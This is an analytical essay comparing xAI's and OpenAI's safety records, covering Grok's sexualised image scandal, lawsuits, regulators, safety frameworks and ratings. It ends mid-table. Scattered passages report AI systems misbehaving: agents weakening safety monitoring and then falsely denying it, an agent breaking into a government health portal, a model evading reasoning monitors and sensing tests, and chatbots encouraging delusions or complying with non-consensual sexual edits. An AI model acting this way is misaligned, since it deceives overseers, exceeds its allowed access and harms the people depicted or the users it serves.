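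The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. Software classified the sampled images, and people checked those that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies three million such images in total. About 100 of the sampled images were sexualised and appeared to show a child, which implies 23,000 in total.

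The sample contained only 100 such images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Other uncertainties are probably larger. It is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. The group also counted people in swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at users' requests, so its total includes some pictures of invented people and probably some of people who had consented.

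In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports this estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is an overstatement, because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised picture that appears to show a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even if only a tenth of the images met that definition, there would have been more than 2,000 in eleven days.

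X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a judge dismissed the suit the next year. The group has been in conflict with Musk, so a second estimate is useful. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The two results are reasonably consistent, given that the Times left out men and children and covered a shorter period.

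The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, also said Grok produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Its analysts found images on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok. The users' claims are weaker evidence than the pictures on X, which Grok's own account posted.

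### Did xAI's restrictions hold?

xAI first restricted the feature on January 9, when it stopped people who did not pay for X from generating or editing images there. Virginia's attorney general later said that this "simply made that generation profitable", as Rankin reports. The criticism is a little unfair, because a paying user leaves a name and card details that the police can follow. But the change did nothing to stop Grok from making the images for anybody who paid.

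On January 14, xAI said it had introduced a broader restriction, limiting image editing for all Grok users, and the British regulator Ofcom called this "a welcome development", according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

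Reuters then tested whether the limits worked. Nine of its reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions. They told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and sometimes that the person was vulnerable or that the picture was meant to humiliate them. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, in mid-January, and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, in late January. The reporters gave the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused.

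This is the best direct comparison of Grok with ChatGPT on sexual images, and Grok did badly. The test was small, and its two rounds may have differed too much to show that Grok was improving. WIRED had also reported in December that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, and its own limited tests confirmed that this worked. Unlike Grok, however, neither chatbot was posting the results under the women's own photographs.

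It isn't clear how well Grok's limits work now. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the Reuters finding in October without dating it, so readers might think it was new. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January about its changes were false or misleading, because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded ways around the limits and that Musk's companies were slow to respond.

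xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" incident, and Virginia quotes from them in its suit. The prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. People do often call adult women girls, but as an instruction to an image generator, this means Grok should lean towards making the picture when someone's age is unclear.

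### What governments did

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the first reports, and the Philippines soon did the same. All three lifted their blocks within about a month, after the company made promises. The official investigations have gone much more slowly.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He does not appear to have announced any further action. A large group of other attorneys general also wrote to xAI that month. They asked how it would stop Grok from producing such images, remove the existing ones and act against the users responsible, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. They also wanted X users to be able to decide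 whether Grok could edit their posts. Oregon and New Mexico signed the letter, and both later sued.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, a law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item."

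The Commission could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the case was still pending on December 3, more than ten months after it began. Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). National authorities have to enforce the ban, but Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for doing so, according to members of the European Parliament cited in The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

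In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation under the Online Safety Act on January 12. On February 3 it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. The act mainly covers services where people share material with one another, so Ofcom can examine what Grok posts on X but not most of what it makes for users in its own app. If Virginia is right that abuse continued in the app, Ofcom cannot investigate a large part of the problem. Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March.

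In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and complaints. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X should have hidden from them, and X had fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet found that X broke the law, and before it could, it would have to issue provisional findings and let X respond. It could then fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site.

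French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that covers both the sexual images and posts by Grok denying the Holocaust.

### The lawsuits, and xAI's answers

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexual images Grok had made of her. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. In March, Baltimore sued xAI, accusing it of breaking the city's consumer protection law. Baltimore's lawyers said it was the largest city to have sued over Grok's images. The companies did not immediately comment, Stempel (2026) reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*.

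A federal suit reported in August accuses xAI of training Grok on confirmed child abuse material, which may be the gravest accusation of all (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026)). If xAI did this, it may not have been deliberate. Developers train image models on huge collections of internet pictures, and in 2023 Stanford researchers found hundreds of known abuse images in a public collection that many developers had used. Child protection groups keep digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse images so that companies can find and delete them. The case will therefore depend largely on whether xAI screened its data and what it did with any matches.

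Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, accusing Musk's companies of deceiving consumers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" for the companies. He argues that xAI tried to catch up with competitors by offering what they refused to make. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, plus the companies' gains from the alleged violations.

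New Mexico went further on December 1 and sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, reports that the complaint is 83 pages long. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans without their consent, including some of real children. The state also accuses xAI of training Grok on photos from X without telling the people who posted them. It is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation.

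(The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) has the wrong plaintiff in its headline. The newspaper also mentions recent action by eight other states against AI platforms, which probably means the eight that sued OpenAI in October.)

New Mexico's allegations about warnings matter most for Musk's testimony. The state says that employees, testers and users repeatedly told the defendants that Grok was prone to making sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement did not date those warnings, but MadRobot reports that the state alleges "years of warnings", which would put some of them before September 2025. If New Mexico can show that those early warnings reached Musk, his claim that xAI put safety first will be hard to excuse as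 mere optimism. In a separate suit, a former engineer says that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

The company, now called SpaceXSI, answered the Virginia and Oregon suits in a statement that Rankin quotes. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. It also said it takes action against accounts, notifies the police, and wants the people responsible prosecuted. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that xAI had already sued a user on July 14, accusing them of turning ordinary photographs into child abuse material.

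xAI has a point about its users, since somebody did ask for every one of those edits, and many of the requests were probably crimes. But a user's guilt does not settle whether the company was careless. Its account of "bad actors" finding ways to misuse the tool also fits the first weeks badly. People did not need any technical skill to get these pictures. They typed a short request in public, and Grok did what they asked.

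No court appears to have ruled on whether the companies are liable in any of these cases. A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Grok made these images itself, and courts have barely begun to decide whether the protection covers an AI system's output. That uncertainty may be one reason the states focus on how the companies designed and advertised Grok.

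### How risky is Grok for children?

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published an assessment of Grok in January 2026. Robbie Torney, who leads its work on AI, said that all chatbots have risks but that Grok was "among the worst we've seen." The organisation's testers had posed as teenagers while using Grok's app, website and X account between November and January.

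They found that Grok did not verify users' ages and failed to notice when someone was obviously a teenager. Its Kids Mode was unreliable, and Grok produced sexual and violent material even when it was on. Grok also gave dangerous advice, such as suggesting that a teenager who complained about overbearing parents move out or fire a gun into the air to get media attention.

Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a "moderate" risk by September 2025, better than Gemini, Meta AI or Character.AI. That supports the view that ChatGPT was safer for children than Grok. But the assessments of ChatGPT and Grok were months apart, and both companies changed their products in between. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also concluded that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were all unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

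### Do these harms bear on Musk's claim about suicide?

Most of the harms Grok has been blamed for, such as undressing strangers in photos, are poor evidence of what it would say to a suicidal user. A company can be careless about sexual images and careful about conversations with suicidal people, because the two need different safeguards. OpenAI may have done the reverse. ChatGPT refused all of the Reuters reporters' requests for sexual images, but if the Raines are right, it also talked their son out of letting his family find out that he was suicidal.

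When Common Sense Media's testers told Grok they were reluctant to talk to an adult about their mental health, Grok supported that reluctance instead of encouraging them to get help. This makes it more plausible that Grok could contribute to a suicide, but it is not evidence that Grok has.

The images could also lead to a suicide that Musk's remark doesn't seem to account for. He compared chatbots by what happens to their users, but most of the people in these pictures had not asked Grok for anything. Some victims of sexual image abuse become suicidal, so someone could die because of Grok without having used it. Nobody appears to have reported such a death. If one occurred, the victim's family might well blame whoever had asked for the picture, and the death would then not be counted among those linked to chatbots.

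The images are much more relevant to Musk's broader claim that xAI puts safety first. When he testified in September, he could not have known about the January scandal, so it does not show that he was lying. But the "spicy" setting was already a month old by then, and The Verge had shown that it would undress a celebrity without being asked. According to Vergnolle, xAI's team for preventing major harms reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025.

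In xAI's defence, letting adults make legal sexual pictures of imaginary people is not unsafe in itself, and xAI did restrict the editor within about three weeks of releasing it to everyone. But by then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation. The problem was also easy to find. Reuters' test needed only nine reporters and some photographs of themselves, and xAI could have run the same test before the release.

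## Does xAI do more about safety than OpenAI?

OpenAI does more about safety than xAI on nearly every measure that outsiders can check. As of early December 2026, it tests its models for more dangers, gives outsiders more access to those models and discloses more of what goes wrong. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave OpenAI a C and xAI an F. But OpenAI has loosened its safety rules, and in October it fired three safety researchers.

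Musk's claim was about priorities, though, and a rich company can employ a large safety team but overrule it whenever its concerns threaten a release. The best evidence of a company's priorities would come from cases where safety conflicted with something else it wanted, and few are on record for either company.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and the second on April 15, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

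In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make a known route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up a new route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

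The index's reviewers objected that the leaders can overrule this group, and that OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists OpenAI among four companies that have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. One rationale for OpenAI's exception is that holding back may achieve little if a rival has already released something dangerous. Musk gave much the same reason for starting xAI instead of pausing.

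xAI's first framework came later. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February 10, 2025, the company said it expected the policy to apply to future models "not currently in development". That left out Grok 3, which it released a week later. It also promised an update within three months, but the next version appears to be the one it dated August 20, six months after the draft and about a month before Musk testified.

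In the August version, xAI (2025) described thresholds that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Under the two numerical thresholds, Grok was supposed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, which tests whether a model will state falsehoods under pressure. Outsiders can check these numbers more easily than OpenAI's descriptions of "High" and "Critical", but a limit that lets a chatbot lie on almost half the questions is very loose.

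xAI (2025) still promised quantitative thresholds in its December version. By the version of June 30, 2026, the numbers had gone. xAI (2026) now covers more dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and says it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". It does not say how much risk is acceptable or who decides. It mentions "risk owners", but no person or committee with the power to stop a release.

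xAI's promise is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. But as long as xAI alone decides what "acceptable" means, it can release almost anything without breaking its word.

Both companies published safety frameworks before many of their competitors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists only twelve developers that had published one, including OpenAI and xAI. Having a framework is weaker evidence of concern for safety now, because California's SB 53 law has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, as TensorFeed explains.

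Neither framework has much to do with suicide, the harm Musk mentioned, and a company could follow either one and still sell a chatbot that encourages it. Both companies wrote their frameworks mainly for catastrophes. xAI lists sycophancy as something that might make loss of control more likely, not as a danger to a lonely user, and OpenAI's three categories do not include suicide.

### What they publish about each model

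A system card, which xAI calls a model card, is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It is most useful on the day of release, when people are deciding whether to use the model.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler on X, without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly for this. The card came out on August 20, six weeks late.

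xAI published a model card on time with Grok 4.1 that November. xAI reported that the model lied on 49% of the MASK questions in one mode, just inside the company's own limit of 50%. Its sycophancy rate was 19% to 23%, about three times Grok 4's rate of 7%. xAI deserves some credit for publishing those figures, but it released this more sycophantic model after families had already sued OpenAI over a sycophantic chatbot.

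OpenAI has also released products before publishing a system card. In February 2025 it released a research tool about three weeks before its card, and in April it released GPT-4.1 with no card, saying it was not a frontier model. That was a better excuse than xAI had for releasing Grok 4 without a card in July, since Grok 4 was xAI's most powerful model yet.

OpenAI's recent cards contain some unflattering results. According to passages that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning. By contrast, one of the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether Grok could do AI research.

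xAI is more open than OpenAI in one way. It publishes some of Grok's system prompts, while OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's. OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave, and xAI has no equivalent. System prompts can be more revealing than a statement of principles, and Virginia is already using xAI's against it in court.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff missed or did not want to look for. OpenAI ranked first in the index on risk assessment, partly because of its external testing. Two of the index's reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks.

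The reviewers also noted that OpenAI pays some of its testers, which may make them less independent, and that it disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The timing matters more as companies give AI agents real work, because an agent can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

In mid-November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, outside assessors that will work inside the company. According to the announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each has an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. It is too early to tell how much the assessors will find or how often OpenAI will remove information or ask for delays.

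xAI does not appear to have made any comparable agreement. In May 2026 it did agree, along with Microsoft and Google, to give the US government early access to its models, according to Insurance Journal. OpenAI had made a similar agreement in August 2024.

The two companies also responded differently when New York's city council asked them to testify about AI safety. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, while the council had to subpoena xAI, by then called SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) notes that the company missed the first hearing. It sent a witness to a second one on October 16.

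### The engineer who says xAI fired him for his warnings

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, testified at the same hearing. He had sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became a manager within months. He says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused to put safeguards in place. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

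That was the month of Musk's deposition.

Kim told the council he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. According to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026), Kim said his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports his testimony that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there.

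xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. At the hearing, SpaceXAI's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed this was a lie. Castillo Madrid works in government relations and may well have had no part in Kim's dismissal. But the lawsuit had been in the national news for four months, so it was an odd choice to send a witness who couldn't answer questions about it. (Menin also showed at the hearing that Grok could still make a sexualized image of her within seconds.)

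Kim is seeking damages, so he has a financial reason to make xAI look bad. No court has ruled on his claims. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which could suggest that he cares about the subject or that he has a cause to promote. His dates are easy to check, though, and so is the scheduled presentation if it appears in xAI's calendars or emails.

Other evidence supports his account of the staffing, including the report that xAI's team for preventing major harms had only two or three members. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people with leading safety roles, including the head of product safety, had left in the weeks before the scandal over sexual images. The next month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job there.

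Some companies do build safe products by having engineers test for danger as part of their ordinary work. Kim's figure may also leave out people who worked on filters or reviewed complaints. But even if everyone at xAI was responsible for safety, their safety work on Grok's image editor was inadequate.

Kim claims that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. If this is true, Musk may have believed what he said in the deposition, but he either did not know what was happening in his own company or did not do enough about it.

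### OpenAI's treatment of its own safety staff

OpenAI has had more public safety disputes than xAI, partly because it is older and has employed many more people to work on safety.

One of the most damaging accounts of OpenAI's safety practices came from its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Murati testified that this was untrue. The board reviewed new models before release, so the false statement could have removed an important check.

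Peters describes this as a lie, while Futurism's *Under Oath* says only that Altman told her so "incorrectly". Altman might have misunderstood his lawyers. Accounts also conflict on whether the board eventually reviewed the model. But Murati also complained more generally that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

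In another case, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

These events happened before Murati left in 2024, so they are better evidence about OpenAI at that time than about OpenAI today. More recently, on October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

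The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an outside tester something important, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treated the three fairly. But if Korbak's account is right, the dismissals weaken OpenAI's outside testing, because testers depend on employees speaking to them freely. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests it had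 not turned against METR itself.

Unlike xAI, OpenAI has published a whistleblowing policy. The index's reviewers said OpenAI's conduct did not match its policy, and cited the reported firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive. OpenAI therefore has only a small lead over xAI in its treatment of dissenters. It has better rules and has at least given a public reason for the October dismissals, but three safety researchers lost their jobs at once.

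### Disclosure of incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing software or using websites.) On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

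OpenAI has sometimes been slow to tell the people affected by an incident. One of its agents broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

xAI has explained some of Grok's failures in public, including the posts about "white genocide" and Hitler. In its latest framework it promises to investigate serious incidents and to send reports to the authorities where the law requires this. It does not appear to publish a list of incidents like OpenAI's.

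This creates the same problem as counting suicides. A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither. OpenAI's 19 cases are evidence that its agents are hard to control, but xAI's lack of a list is not evidence that Grok is easier.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from the companies' own documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged them.

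| Area | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (tests for dangerous abilities) | C+ | D- |
| Current harms (benchmarks and real incidents) | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | D |
| Existential safety (plans to control far more powerful AI) | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D |
| Overall | C (2.28) | F (0.65) |

The scores are on a scale of 0 to 4.3. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but the tables list it as C. xAI got a D in the previous edition and has since fallen from fourth place to seventh.

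The reviewers criticized xAI for Grok's sexual images and found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team". They also criticized OpenAI over Adam Raine's death, so the index covers the harm Musk was talking about. They still rated OpenAI higher than xAI on current harms.

The method has weaknesses. The institute can't verify most of what companies say, and it admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not this one, so some of its practices may be better than they look. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement against superintelligence, so a company could score badly on both simply because it disagrees with the institute.

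None of this could plausibly close a gap of 1.63 points. The reviewers gave xAI failing grades in three of the six areas, including actual harms.

Any bias from the institute's connections would probably favour Musk. He has funded the institute and signed its pause letter, and Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, was his expert witness against OpenAI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Russell appears to have one. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how he graded the two companies.

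OpenAI also scored higher than xAI in older ratings. In July 2025, two months before the deposition, the institute gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. That month SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave OpenAI 33% and xAI 18%. The ratings aren't fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess frameworks.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, conceded at the trial under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She called this a "speculative opinion", so it adds little support for the grades.

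### The best case for xAI

The best evidence for xAI is Musk's statement in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down, and it would have exposed developers to lawsuits if their carelessness caused a disaster. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but his support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence because the bill would have applied to xAI, which was then building its largest model. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should deal with such risks, and the governor vetoed it.

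Musk's support for SB 1047 is probably the clearest case in which he took a safety position that could have cost xAI money. The explanation that he wanted to burden his competitors isn't very convincing, because xAI would have had to meet the same requirements with far fewer people.

OpenAI's record on regulation is worse than Musk's. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI also opposed SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025. They criticized the company's connection to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws.

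xAI has done less for regulation as a company than Musk has done in person. The reviewers found it largely silent on policy apart from his support for SB 1047. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, but not the rest, while OpenAI signed the whole code. And in December 2025 it sued California to block a law that requires developers to describe their training data. That law is about transparency more than safety, but the lawsuit fits badly with the idea that xAI welcomes public scrutiny.

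In the tests that compared Grok and ChatGPT directly, Grok did worse on sexual images. With a suicidal user, it did worse than GPT-5.2 and no better than GPT-4o. Defenders of xAI could also argue that frameworks and cards are paperwork, and that OpenAI is simply better at producing it. That objection would be serious if Grok had behaved better than ChatGPT in these tests.

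## How did OpenAI and others answer Musk's charge about suicides?

Sam Altman answered the charge on X in January 2026, about five weeks before Musk's deposition became public. He wrote that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and some of them might be fragile. He also wrote that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system sold by Musk's car company, Tesla. His figure was roughly right as a count of deaths, but citing it didn't answer Musk's charge about ChatGPT. When the deposition came out, the press mostly reported Musk's remark alongside Grok's own scandals.

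### The exchange on X

On January 19, Musk shared a report about a murder-suicide by a man, presumably Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had delusional conversations with ChatGPT. According to Complex, Musk called it "diabolical" and wrote that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide". He added that AI must "not pander to delusions" if it is to be safe. The next day he shared a post that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths, and wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

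Musk had made much the same charge under oath four months earlier, but qualified it with "apparently". He dropped the qualifier on X, although no court had ruled on any of the deaths in the meantime. Soelberg's family alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion about his mother, which is different from talking him into killing her.

Grok would also have trouble meeting the standard Musk posted on delusions. Five months before his post, Grok's companion Ani had been encouraging Adam Hourican's delusions, though the press had not yet reported this.

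Altman replied within hours, complaining that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT "too restrictive" and now claimed it was "too relaxed", NDTV (2026) reported. He said OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while keeping ChatGPT useful for everyone else. He also criticized Autopilot, saying he had ridden in a car using it only once and had thought it "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026). He added, "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions."

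Altman didn't say which decisions he meant. He was probably thinking of the sexual images, since xAI had restricted Grok's image editor only six days earlier. Grok would have been a closer comparison to ChatGPT than a car, but Altman had no suicide linked to Grok to cite.

Altman's complaint that Musk was inconsistent is fairly weak. A chatbot can both refuse too many harmless requests and encourage delusions, so Musk can object to both without contradicting himself. Altman's point about the trade-off is stronger, since a chatbot that ended every conversation about death would be useless to a novelist or a grieving widow. But the worst allegations don't involve this trade-off. No other user would have lost anything if ChatGPT had encouraged Adam Raine to let his family find out that he was suicidal.

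Altman did not dispute the number of deaths or deny that ChatGPT had contributed to them. He called them "tragic and complicated situations" and said OpenAI felt "huge responsibility". In court, OpenAI has denied responsibility for the harm the Raines allege, PolitiFact reported. The two statements sound very different but are compatible, since a company can feel responsible for its users without accepting legal liability for a death.

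### Where the nine deaths came from

Musk shared a post from DogeDesigner, a cryptocurrency influencer account. The post gave no source for its numbers, and Forbes could not verify them, according to Gizbot's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’*.

The most likely source of DogeDesigner's figures is an article by Harrison Dupré on the news site Futurism, published shortly after the seven lawsuits of November 2025. *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade* also gave nine publicly reported deaths, including five suicides that had led to lawsuits. The match could be a coincidence, but no other source for both numbers is obvious.

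Even the original article doesn't clearly support the total of nine. Besides the five suicides, Harrison Dupré describes the deaths of Soelberg, his mother, and a man with bipolar disorder who died in an encounter with police after a breakdown centred on ChatGPT. That makes eight, and the article's photo caption also gives "at least eight". The ninth may be Sophie Rottenberg, but the article doesn't name her.

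The nine deaths also differ in kind. Soelberg's mother was killed, and nobody has suggested that her own use of ChatGPT harmed her. The five suicides are closest to what Musk described in his deposition, and in each case the link to ChatGPT was an allegation in a lawsuit.

DogeDesigner's post was careless, but it did not exaggerate the number of suicides, and its count was out of date. Soelberg's estate sued in December and Austin Gordon's mother sued in January, which brought the number of suicides alleged in lawsuits to seven by the end of that month.

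The lemonade in the article's title was a highly caffeinated drink that the restaurant chain Panera had dropped by May 2024, after families blamed the drink for two deaths. Ryan Marino, a physician, pointed out that ChatGPT had now been blamed for four times as many. Like Musk's comparison with Grok, this does not account for how many people use each product. It works better as an argument about how companies respond, because Panera withdrew its drink without waiting for proof.

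### What the Autopilot figure counts

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Altman gave no source for "more than 50" deaths. He used the word "apparently", as Musk had in the deposition, probably because he was also repeating something he had read. His number was consistent with public tallies. One listed 65 reported deaths by October 2025, 54 of them verified.

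Such tallies count deaths that happened while Autopilot was on, whether or not it was to blame. TSLAQ's *Tesla Deaths* (2024) also includes fatal crashes in which Autopilot was only claimed to be on. TSLAQ is a loose group of Tesla critics and short sellers, who make money if the company's share price falls, so it has no reason to keep the number low.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, looked more closely at what had happened. It reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Of these, 29 were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

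| Type of crash | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 13 |
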